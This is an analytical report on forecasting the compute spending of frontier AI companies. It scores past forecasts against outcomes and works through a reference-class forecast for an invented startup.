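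Chip production could speed up, but not easily. In 2025 the main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and advanced packaging, the process that joins the two. According to Epoch AI, the supply of processors was not a bottleneck. More processor factories would therefore not have produced many more finished AI chips that year. Supply can still jump in a single quarter. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, partly because Broadcom moved to a more powerful chip.

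### Power and capital

Chips also need electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, a growth factor of 2.3 a year. OpenAI's total capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and the company expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. Newer chips do more per watt, so computing power could grow faster than power capacity.

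Developers can work on several sites at once, as Anthropic's partners did, but each site needs a large grid connection, permits and equipment, which take time to get. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates from Anthropic's deals that the company's capacity will rise from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade, though it warns that the timing could be imprecise. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would cost about $1.1 trillion to build.

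Most of that money has to come from other companies, especially the large cloud companies that own the data centres. The industry's capital spending of nearly $1 trillion a year is almost 1% of the world's economic output, and it takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the expansion. Their capital spending has grown about 70% a year. If it equals 80% of their operating profits one year, then grows another 70% the next while profits grow 20%, it will reach 113% of profits, and the companies will have to borrow or slow down.

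Keeping the world's compute growing by a factor of 4 each year would be harder still. Even with improving chips, capital spending would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 each year, from $1 trillion to more than $7 trillion in two years.

### Will financing hold budgets back?

Epoch AI concludes from its case study that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders arranged much of the $50 billion in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and they lent $4.5 billion of it without Broadcom's support. The $63 billion deal followed within months. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by listing its shares in November. It already had $131 billion.

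Others think Anthropic's commitments have outrun the revenue it can count on. Dina (2026) reports one analyst's doubts in *Anthropic's S-1 compute plans are 'highly uncertain', analyst says*. Anthropic tells investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculates that the company's earlier valuation of $965 billion required $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030. Reaching that from the third quarter's annualised $68 billion would take growth of 50–60% a year. With that much revenue, Anthropic could easily afford its present commitments of about $117 billion a year, but no disclosure can confirm revenue four years in advance.

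Smaller cloud companies may run into trouble first. Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all if they can't get it. In October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centres. Musk has a stake in the matter, since SpaceX competes with those companies to rent out chips. The $63 billion deal, announced a day later, suggests that lenders were still willing to lend when a company like Broadcom shared the risk.

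A rough calculation with Anthropic's own figures supports the first view, at least until 2030. In this calculation, revenue follows the slowdown path and levels off at about $84 billion a year, other cash costs stay at $18 billion a year, and Anthropic pays every commitment on schedule. It would then fall short by about $7 billion in the first year and $51 billion a year after that, for a total of about $173 billion by the end of 2030. Its savings and the money from the share sale come to $212 billion, which would cover the shortfall. If revenue instead fell by a third after the first year, the money would run out during 2030.

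Long before then, a company in that position would stop signing new contracts, and lenders would become much less willing to finance its next expansion. Its compute budget would keep rising for a while under its existing contracts, by about 25% a year in Anthropic's case. A fall in revenue growth would therefore slow the growth of a frontier company's compute spending years before it caused a missed payment.

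## How outside forecasters predicted compute spending, and how they did

People have published forecasts of AI compute since at least 2018, so there is now a record to score. Hardly anyone forecast a startup's yearly compute bill. Most predicted the size or cost of the largest training run, and a few estimated what one company was already spending. The measure used here is

error ratio = forecast ÷ outcome,

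so a ratio of 2 means the forecast was double the outcome, and 0.5 means it was half.

### Extending the trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute used in the largest training runs from 2012 onwards and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about tenfold a year. The paper argued that the trend could continue for several more years and that being confident of an early end would be a mistake, but it made no firm forecast. Brockman went further and told a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years.

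Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied that nobody could pay for such growth for long. The largest experiment to date, DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. The price of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey then set two ceilings. A company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, the share that went to the Manhattan Project. The time to reach a ceiling is

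years = (1.1 to 1.4) × log₁₀(ceiling ÷ $10 million),

which gives about four years for a company and five to six for the government. Much cheaper specialised chips could add three or four years, so Carey gave the trend 3.5 to 10 years at most. (A slip in converting units makes the periods a few months too long, which doesn't affect the argument.)

The trend was already over. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. Ten doublings is a factor of 1,024, so extending the trend for those three years gave a forecast more than 500 times too high. Over a longer period, Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025 was about 3,100 times AlphaGo Zero's total, while tenfold growth each year would have made it 56 million times.

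Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it stopped at about a two-thousandth of the company ceiling, so money didn't stop it. A better explanation is that much of the earlier growth was a one-off. According to OpenAI's post, most large results in 2012–14 used one to eight chips, and researchers then learned to use hundreds at once. Going from eight chips to a thousand is cheap, but going from there to a hundred thousand is expensive.

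Spending has also approached limits that forecasters considered distant. OpenAI's post cited the world's total hardware budget, $1 trillion a year, as one such limit. Spending on AI infrastructure alone is now close to that amount.

### Asking what a company would be willing to pay

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The model included a forecast of the most anyone would spend on compute for a single training run. Hadshar, who compared Cotra's inputs with later forecasts, quotes Cotra's reasoning at length.

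Cotra expected the first $1 billion training run by 2025. That required spending to double every six months, or grow fourfold a year, which seemed consistent with the recent pace and with what companies like Google could afford. Cotra also expected companies to pay for runs of a few hundred million dollars based on promising research alone.

Beyond that, Cotra based the forecast on how much money a company could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and a large technology company might borrow 10–50% of its market value, which was then close to $1 trillion. A company could therefore raise hundreds of billions for a transformative project by 2040. Cotra estimated that the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final run, which left about $100 billion for that run. Going from $1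 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires spending to grow by a factor of only 1.36 a year. After that, Cotra expected spending to level off at about 1% of the largest country's economic output, a limit based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

Grok 4's training run, the most expensive known run of 2025, cost about $490 million. Cotra's forecast was twice that, or about 2.5 times after inflation, because she used 2020 dollars. That is a good result for a five-year forecast of something that grew about a hundredfold. The estimate that the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run has also held up well, since research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai came to roughly 5 to 11 times the cost of their final runs.

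The later part of Cotra's forecast looks too low. It reaches $1.4 billion in 2026, within the $1.2–1.7 billion range extrapolated earlier for a frontier run in mid-2026, but doesn't reach $100 billion until 2040. If costs keep growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year after 2026, the first $100 billion run will come between late 2029 and late 2032. Limits on chips and revenue could delay it, but probably not until 2040.

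### Asking a panel

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts debated in teams and updated their forecasts. For one question, they forecast how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives median forecasts for the end of 2024 of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. Training it cost about $40 million if the chips were owned, or $80 million if they were rented. The superforecasters' median was below the cost of a model that OpenAI had already trained but not yet announced.

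The size of the error depends on which training run counts. GPT-4.5 came out two months after the deadline, but much of its training probably took place in 2024. If it counts, the outcome was about $390 million, and the superforecasters' forecast was too low by a factor of 11 and the experts' by a factor of 6.5. If only models released by the deadline count, the outcome was at least GPT-4's $80 million, and the two forecasts were too low by factors of at least 2.3 and 1.3.

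The forecasts for later years were much worse. Superforecasters' answers implied growth of 6.4–11% a year between 2024 and 2050, and experts' answers implied 5.7–19.5%. Those rates are averages over the whole period, so the panel may have expected faster growth at first. Applying them to the medians gives $51–65 million in 2030 for superforecasters and $84–175 million for experts. At the superforecasters' highest rate, 11% a year, a run as expensive as Grok 4's wouldn't have happened until about 2050.

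The forecasters' written reasons explain much of this. Many started from the cost of current projects and added a modest amount. They noted that training costs had been stuck around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that the Chinchilla result pointed to smaller models and a shortage of text. One expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla. Another suggested that recent spending had been "researchers showing off". Some also repeated the 2018 argument that the old trend would have reached $200 billion by 2023–24, more than any company could pay. A few pointed out that wealthy rivals had strong reasons to keep spending, but the median forecasts reflected little of this.

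Better data alone didn't make forecasts accurate. In May 2023, Epoch AI published a model whose default inputs were a cost of $60 million for the largest training run and spending growth of 34–91% a year. These imply a cost of $108–220 million in 2025, which was 2 to 5 times too low. Epoch AI presented the defaults as extrapolations of past trends rather than its staff's considered view.

A shorter extrapolation in dollars would have done better. Cottier and colleagues found that costs at rental prices had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year through 2023. At that rate, the $80 million cost of GPT-4 in March 2023 extrapolates to about $680 million by July 2025, or 1.4 times the estimate for Grok 4.

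This fits the tournament's wider results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions have been settled, and individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Even the group's median forecast, which is usually much more accurate than individual forecasts, didn't clearly beat it. This is partly because many questions involved quantities that change slowly. On four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But the panel was far too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so it wasn't pessimistic about technology in general.

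Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has the best public record on the size of the largest training run. For the first date in its question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used*, the community's median was 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, 26% above the outcome of 13,500 (about 1.2×10^24 FLOP). The outcome was well inside the middle half of the predictions, which ran from 7,700 to 37,300. The true figure may have been higher, because the question could only count runs that outsiders knew about. Cotra had warned in 2020 about the delay between finishing a run and publishing it.

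Other Metaculus questions are less useful. *Amplified forecasting* (2020) asked people to predict one researcher's informed forecast of the largest run before 2030, and it resolved as ambiguous. *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) has only three forecasters, who expect 64.8 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had roughly 1.74 million at the end of 2025, which was 10–15% of the world's total, so the world had about 12–17 million. To reach 64.8 million in two years, that stock would have to grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.4 each year, and it tripled in 2025. Unless growth slows a lot, this forecast will be too low.

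A newer panel may be making the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* surveyed forecasters in late 2025 about the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, those with at least 100 megawatts each. Experts expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and superforecasters 86, up from 36 in 2024. The experts' figure implies growth of 17% a year. Anthropic's deals would add about 28 gigawatts by the end of the decade, and OpenAI's plans about 10 by 2027. Together that is two-thirds of the growth experts expected, leaving only a third for Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and China. Both companies could miss their plans, and the survey closed before Anthropic signed most of its contracts.

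### Writing a scenario

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It extrapolated growth in training compute of about half an order of magnitude a year, then worked out the chips, money and power required.

| For about 2026 | Aschenbrenner | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster, H100-equivalents | 1 million | 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 0.67 |
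| Yearly AI investment, whole industry | $500 billion | approaching $1 trillion | about 0.5 |
| Annualised AI revenue of one large company | $100 billion | $65 billion (Anthropic, July) | 1.5 |

Many readers thought these numbers were far-fetched in 2024, but two of the three were too low. The revenue comparison is only approximate because Aschenbrenner meant a company like Google or Microsoft, and neither reports AI revenue in a comparable way. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $100 billion in August 2026.

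The essay next predicts a cluster of 10 million H100-equivalents around 2028, costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and one of 100 million around 2030, costing over $1 trillion. Each step multiplies the cluster's size by ten in two years, or by 3.2 a year. The 2028 cluster would take up most of the world's present supply of chips, and the 2030 cluster would exceed it. Being nearly right about 2026 is only weak evidence that the essay will be right about these later clusters.

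*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, gave its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts. The scenario was almost exactly right on power, and its estimate of computing capacity was 1.4 times OpenAI's figure, though the forecast covered only nine months.

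The compute forecast behind the scenario predicted that the world's total compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That implies about 41 million at the end of 2026. The world had 12–17 million at the end of 2025, and if that triples again in 2026, the total will be 35–52 million, which would put the forecast on track. Its starting figure was a little too high and its growth rate a little too low, and the two errors have roughly cancelled out.

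Both scenarios forecast compute more accurately than the 2022 panel. They drew on later data, which helped a great deal, but they also assumed that companies would keep finding money as long as the models improved, while the panel had mostly assumed that companies would lose interest.

### Estimating what one company spends now

An estimate of present spending should be much easier than a forecast, and Anthropic's accounts make it possible to check two of them.

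Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $6.8 billion, about 7% below the actual figure. Its estimate of Anthropic's other costs was much further off, at $2.9 billion compared with $5.3 billion in the accounts. The leaked loss of $5.2 billion was before interest, tax and depreciation, while Dina reports an operating loss of $8.06 billion. Loss figures in investor presentations often leave out pay in shares as well, which may explain much of the difference. The difference did not affect the compute estimate, which came from separate figures for training costs and gross margin.

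Zitron instead obtained the monthly bills that Amazon's cloud business sent Anthropic. Comparing the 2025 bills with the total compute expense in Anthropic's accounts shows how much of its compute spending they covered.

| 2025 | Amazon bill, US$ million | All compute expense, US$ million | Amazon's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 610 | 940 | 65% |
| Second quarter | 830 | 1,390 | 60% |
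| Third quarter | 1,226 | 2,050 | 60% |

Amazon's share was about 57% in 2024, so it hardly changed in almost two years. Anyone who knew the share could have estimated Anthropic's total compute spending from its Amazon bills alone. Zitron didn't know it, but guessed in Where's Your Ed At that Anthropic had spent about as much with Google as with Amazon in 2024. Doubling the Amazon bill gives $2.7 billion for that year, against an actual $2.4 billion, and $5.3 billion for the first nine months of 2025, against the $4.38 billion Sacra reports. The estimates are therefore 1.1 and 1.2 times those totals.

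The estimate of Anthropic's revenue for those nine months, pieced together from press reports of annualised figures, was $2.55 billion, close to the $2.545 billion in the accounts. Zitron had suspected that the leaked revenue figures might be too high, but the accounts support them.

Zitron went wrong on total spending in 2024. He added a reported cash burn of $5.6 billion to revenue of up to $600 million, got $6.2 billion, and found $4.85 billion of it unexplained by the Amazon bills. Anthropic's operating loss that year was $2.98 billion on revenue of about $0.4 billion, so its expenses were only $3.4 billion. Most of the gap was the one-off advance payment for access to data centres, which was more than half of the cash burn. Subtracting half of the cash burn from Zitron's $6.2 billion gives $3.4 billion, which matches the actual expenses, although the press had reported the payment's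 size only roughly.

### What companies told their investors

Over short periods, a company's private projections beat any outsider's because the company knows its own contracts and plans. Anthropic projected $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit for the second quarter of 2026, according to press reports collected in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The actual figures were $11.6 billion and $974 million. In September 2024, OpenAI told investors to expect $11.6 billion of revenue in 2025, and it took in about $13 billion.

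Over longer periods, companies have mostly spent more than they projected. In 2023, Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on its next model, but its actual compute spending was about $1.9 billion. In 2024, it burned roughly twice as much cash as it had projected, a difference of nearly $3 billion, mainly because of the advance payment. OpenAI raised its spending plan through 2030 by more than 40% within five months.

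Early in 2025, Anthropic told investors that it would burn $3 billion that year. Its operations used $2 billion in the first nine months, so the projection was roughly on target. But its operating loss for the full year was $8.06 billion. Pay in shares, and probably compute it had paid for in advance in 2024, added to the loss without using cash in 2025. Although the projection was accurate, a forecaster who used it as a guide to compute spending would have been badly misled.

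Anthropic also expected to stop burning cash in 2027. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

### Which mistakes keep coming back

The most common mistake is to treat what companies can afford today as a fixed limit. Carey based that limit on the research budgets of 2017, and some of the tournament's teams based it on the spending cuts of 2022. Budgets grew because the models became useful and investors paid in advance for the usefulness they expected. Cotra avoided most of this error by asking how much a company could raise if the potential returns were large enough, and made the best long-range forecast of the group.

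Chips, power and revenue do limit growth, so an affordability limit has some use in a forecast. But the limit should rise with the funding available for compute. For a startup, that means estimating how much the next investor or customer could provide, rather than comparing the forecast with last year's bank balance.

People also confuse the cost of one run with a year's bill. Carey set the ceiling for companies as if a single experiment could take a whole research budget. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took about a tenth of research compute, so a more realistic ceiling for one run would have been nearer $2 billion than $20 billion. That error pushed the ceiling up, while holding budgets fixed pushed it down. Mistaking the cost of one run for the whole year's bill makes a forecast far too low.

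Forecasters have often underestimated revenue too, and revenue made the budgets of 2026 possible. Some of the tournament's forecasters doubted that more training would bring in much profit. Even Anthropic's estimate for a single quarter was 6% too low. But revenue sometimes falls short of forecasts. The press estimated that Anthropic would earn $400–600 million in 2024, and it earned slightly less than $400 million.

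Outside forecasts can change a lot within a few months. In June 2026, FutureSearch's median forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 was $93 billion. It rose to $140 billion in August, after Anthropic disclosed a very strong July, fell to $112 billion in October, and rose again to $128 billion in November. The highest of these four forecasts for the same month is 1.5 times the lowest. A compute budget that depends on revenue is at least as uncertain as the revenue forecast.

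The forecasts that were too high treated a burst of growth as the normal pace. OpenAI's 2018 trend is the most extreme example. Forecasters could now make the same mistake with Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, which would annualise to nearly tenfold growth.

### The errors as ratios

The table lists forecasts from the longest-range to the shortest. A ratio below 1 means the forecast was too low. The forecasts aren't a random sample, because people mostly remember and check the well-known ones.

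| Forecast | Years ahead | Forecast figure | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, cost of the largest run in 2025 | 5 | $1 billion | $0.49 billion | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, growth in the largest run to 2021 | 3 | about 1,000-fold | less than 2-fold | over 500 |
| Superforecasters, largest run by end of 2024 | 2 | $35 million | $80–390 million | 0.09–0.44 |
| Experts, the same | 2 | $60 million | $80–390 million | 0.15–0.75 |
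| Epoch AI's 2023 defaults, largest run in 2025 | 2 | $108–220 million | $490 million | 0.22–0.45 |
| Aschenbrenner, largest cluster in 2026 | 2 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 million | 0.67 |
| Aschenbrenner, industry investment in 2026 | 2 | $500 billion | nearly $1 trillion | about 0.5 |
| Anthropic's 2023 plan, compute over 18 months | 1.5 | $1 billion | $1.9 billion | 0.53 |
| OpenAI, its revenue in 2025 | 1 | $11.6 billion | $13 billion | 0.89 |
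| *AI 2027*, leading company's compute at end of 2025 | under 1 | 2.5 million H100-equivalents | 1.74 million | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | under 1 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 0.94 |
| Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute in 2025 | 0 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 0.93 |
| Zitron's guess, Anthropic's compute in 2024 | 0 | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion | 1.1 |
| Metaculus, largest run at the first date | not known | 17,000 petaFLOPS-days | 13,500 | 1.3 |

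Nine of the fourteen forecasts were too low. All of those that looked no more than a year ahead were within about 40% of the outcome. The eight that looked further ahead typically missed by a factor of about 2.5, either too high or too low, measured from the middle of each range. A five-year forecast for a new startup should have a range that extends at least that factor above and below its central estimate, even before allowing for the chance that the company drops out.

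## A worked forecast for a newly funded startup

A forecast for one company can start from that company's plans or from what happened to similar companies. The second approach is called reference-class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) illustrates it with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped a team write a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one member, an expert on curricula, tried to remember how similar teams had fared. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years.

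The forecaster first picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, then works out the distribution of their outcomes, and then places the new project within that distribution. In practice, this means moving a first guess towards the class average and widening the range around it.

There is little published advice on choosing between reference classes. In an interview quoted by Conversable Economist (2023), Kahneman guessed that Flyvbjerg would recommend using more than one class and thinking harder if their forecasts differ.

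Flyvbjerg concedes that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the past. That matters a lot here, because in 2021 no startup had spent close to $40 billion a year on compute.

### Testing the method on Anthropic in 2021

Anthropic is a test case chosen with hindsight. It is one of the three startups that reached the frontier, so testing on it favors a method that assumes fast growth.

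In May 2021 a forecaster had little to go on except the $124 million Series A that Anthropic had just announced. If 70% of the money went on compute over two years, the starting budget was

$124 million × 0.7 ÷ 2 = $43 million a year.

Taking that as the budget for 2021 and multiplying it by 3 or 4 each year gives the following forecasts.

| Year | Growth factor 3 | Growth factor 4 | Actual compute expense |
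|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.39 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion | about $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | $3.5 billion | $11 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2026 | $11 billion | $44 billion | $29–36 billion (projected) |

The actual figure falls between the two forecasts every year. You's estimate of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 is close to $40 billion annualised, which implies that spending has grown by an average factor of about 3.8 a year since mid-2021. If the $43 million instead describes the twelve months after the round closed, the factor is 4.2.

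This result is less impressive than it looks, because the test uses several pieces of information that weren't available at the time of the forecast. The 70% comes from Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending in 2025, and the company's accounts later showed a share of 58%. With 58%, the starting budget is $36 million and must grow 3.5-fold a year to reach the 2023 figure.

The growth factors are a bigger problem, because nobody could have shown in May 2021 that 4 was the right choice. A forecaster could have found a factor of 4 in Cotra's work on the largest training runs, published the year before, but OpenAI's 2018 trend of tenfold growth was better known. Using that trend would have given a forecast of $4.3 billion for 2023, ten times too high.

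Most of the money for this growth also came later. Anthropic raised a bigger round in 2022, and Fortune (2026) dates Amazon's first investment to 2023. Customers contributed little at first, with annualised revenue of $87 million in January 2024, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The method therefore amounted to forecasting that investors would keep funding Anthropic, which they did.

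The same recipe, with a growth factor of 3, does worse on other startups.

| Round | Starting budget | Forecast two years later | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021: $124 million | $43 million | $0.39 billion | $0.43 billion |
| MiniMax, 2022: $86 million | $30 million | $0.27 billion | $0.17 billion |
| Character.AI, 2023: $150 million | $53 million | $0.47 billion | Had stopped building large models |
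| Inflection, 2023: $1.3 billion | $455 million | $4.1 billion | Had left the frontier race |

The method works tolerably for companies that continue operating but fails completely for those that don't, so a forecast for a new startup needs a separate branch for each outcome.

### The first-year budget

Plover is an invented startup in California. In mid-December 2026 it raises $1 billion, its first outside money, to build general models that match the best. It has well-known founders, no product and no revenue, and it will rent its chips. Dean announced a real round of similar size, $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, the same month.

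A first estimate of Plover's 2027 compute budget is $350 million, assuming it spends 70% of its funding round on compute, spread evenly over two years. Earlier startups that raised very large sums tended to spend, or plan to spend, around 35% of the money on compute in the following year, which gives about the same figure. An 80% range of $200–610 million seems reasonable. At $4.50 an hour, $350 million rents about 8,900 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips all year.

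The second estimate starts from the cost of training a frontier model. No developer has published that cost for a late-2026 run, so it has to be assumed. Extrapolating from Grok 4 gives $1.2–1.7 billion for mid-2026, or about $1.4 billion. A company learning from others might spend 8 times as much on research compute as on its final runs, which comes to about $11 billion a year.

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty. Averaging them would be a mistake, because their geometric mean is about $2 billion, twice what Plover has in the bank. The larger estimate, based on the training run, is what the company would need to spend to match the leaders now. Its budget will be close to the smaller estimate, which is what it can spend given its funding round, so the forecast for 2027 is $350 million.

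If Plover had raised much more than it needed, its need would have set the compute budget, and the rest of the money would have stayed in the bank. Here the need is larger than the round, which is a warning about the later years. Plover can't match the best models with its first round, so it has to train a smaller one that persuades investors to fund the next step.

With a multiplier of 8, Plover's $350 million includes about $44 million for final runs. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the American startup Arcee built an open model with 400 billion parameters for about $20 million, and that investors now value the company at more than $1 billion. So Plover can afford to make a good model, but not one of the best.

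### Three branches and their probabilities

The forecast considers three scenarios for Plover through 2031, its fifth year. In the first, it is still at the frontier. In the second, it narrows its aim, which here includes training general models some way behind the leaders. In the third, a larger company absorbs it, or it closes.

Of the fourteen startups founded by 2023, three reached the frontier (21%) and eight followed behind it or narrowed their focus (57%). Larger companies absorbed two of the remaining three, and the third went bankrupt (21% together). Defining the reference class differently gives a frontier rate between 17% and 43%.

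These rates disagree, and Kahneman's advice in that case is to think harder. The 43% rate, from startups that had raised $1 billion by the end of 2024, is too high for Plover, because several of those startups had good models before they raised the money. Plover's round also buys less than one frontier training run, while Inflection's $1.3 billion would have bought more than a dozen runs at GPT-4's price. Investors may also be getting more selective. Azhar (2026), in *Madness and mayhem*, describes the start of a correction in AI companies that November and calls it "a flight to quality, not a collapse", which helps Anthropic but probably hurts a company with nothing to sell. But Rojas reports a $1 billion round for Mirendil the same month, so investors are still funding new labs.

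All this justifies a figure somewhat below 21%, but the reference class is small, so a large adjustment would be guesswork. The forecast is a 15% chance of staying at the frontier, 60% of narrowing and 25% of leaving.

### How fast each branch grows

For the frontier branch, the low end of the growth range is a factor of 2.7 a year, OpenAI's recent average. The high end is the growth Plover would need to keep up. If OpenAI's compute spending grew by a factor of 1.65 a year, as its July plan implied, it would reach about $610 billion in 2031. xAI reached the frontier in 2025 on roughly a quarter of OpenAI's spending, and a quarter of $610 billion is about $153 billion. To reach that from $350 million in four years, Plover's spending would have to grow by a factor of 4.6 a year. The geometric mean of the two ends is 3.52.

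In the narrowing branch, spending might stay flat or grow by a factor of up to 2.25 a year, about MiniMax's rate from 2023 to 2025, with a geometric midpoint of 1.5. In the third branch, spending grows by a factor of 1 to 3 in 2028 and then stops, because the company has either closed or transferred its researchers to another company. Such transfer deals are still common. The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026) describes Nvidia's $6 billion arrangement with Poolside as Nvidia's third to combine a licence, hiring and an investment.

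| Compute, US$ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2031 at the low and high growth factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the frontier (15%) | 0.35 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 15 | 54 | 19–157 |
| Narrows its aim (60%) | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.35–9 |
| Absorbed or closes (25%) | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

World chip supply doesn't limit any of these paths, since Plover starts with a tiny share of it, but money might. On the frontier path, if compute is 70% of its spending, Plover's $1 billion lasts about 17 months, so it needs a second funding round by spring 2028.

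By 2031 customers would have to pay for most of the compute bill. If compute takes 58% of revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, a $54 billion bill requires $93 billion of revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, almost five and a half years after its Series A (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Plover would have to earn slightly more than that in its fifth year. This isn't impossible, but 15% looks more likely to be too high than too low.

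### Median, mean and range

To combine the branches, we treat each range as the middle 80% of a lognormal distribution, in which an estimate is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. We also assume that a company's growth factor stays the same for all four years and doesn't depend on the first-year budget.

Plover's forecast compute spending in 2031 then has a median of $1.3 billion, a mean of $15 billion and an 80% range from zero to $40 billion. The range starts at zero because the company has a 25% chance of no longer buying compute by 2031. The median is nearly four times the first-year budget, and the mean is 43 times.

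The mean is the average for each branch, weighted by its probability:

0.15 × $84 billion + 0.60 × $4.3 billion + 0.25 × 0 = $15 billion

The frontier branch accounts for $12.6 billion of that, or 83%, even though it is the least likely of the three. Within the branch, the average is $84 billion although the middle path reaches only $54 billion, because growing 4.6x a year instead of 3.52x adds about $100 billion to the 2031 budget, while growing 2.7x a year reduces it by only $35 billion.

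Plover has about a one in six chance of spending more than the mean of $15 billion. If its board budgeted for that amount, it would most likely be planning for a company several times larger than the one it gets. A cloud provider hoping to supply a hundred startups like Plover should use the mean, because a few big customers would make up for the small ones. But the startups would be competing for the same investors and customers, so their spending wouldn't average out as reliably as it would if their results were independent.

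### Which input matters most

The table moves one input at a time to the ends of its range and holds the others fixed. When the chance of staying at the frontier changes, the probabilities of the other two branches shrink or grow in proportion.

| Input | Range | Mean in 2031, US$ billion | Median in 2031, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying at the frontier | 6–47% | 8–41 | 1.0–8.9 |
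| Growth factor at the frontier | 2.7–4.6 | 6–28 | 1.3 (no change) |
| First-year budget | $200–610 million | 8–24 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Growth factor after narrowing | 1.0–2.25 | 13–19 | 0.3–8.1 |

The mean depends most on the chance of staying at the frontier, with the frontier growth factor close behind. Each moves the mean about fivefold. The most important input for the median is how fast a company grows after it stops trying to match the leaders, which moves the median about 25-fold. Hardly any public data exists on this growth rate. MiniMax and Z.ai are the only followers with published accounts, and both have trouble buying chips. Better figures on Mistral or Cohere would improve a forecast for a typical startup more than another year of Anthropic's accounts would.

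The first-year budget is the easiest input to research, but it changes the mean only about threefold, less than either of the frontier inputs. A forecaster could spend a week working out whether Plover will rent 8,000 or 12,000 chips and hardly improve the five-year forecast.

If the chance of leaving rose to 50%, the median would be zero, regardless of the other numbers.

### Revising after a second round

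A second round changes both the budget and the probabilities. In the budget, the new round replaces the old growth path for the coming year. Suppose Plover raises $5 billion at the start of 2028. If it spends 0.35 of that on compute that year, its compute budget will be about $1.75 billion, five times the 2027 figure. The forecaster shouldn't also multiply by 3.52, because the round already pays for the growth.

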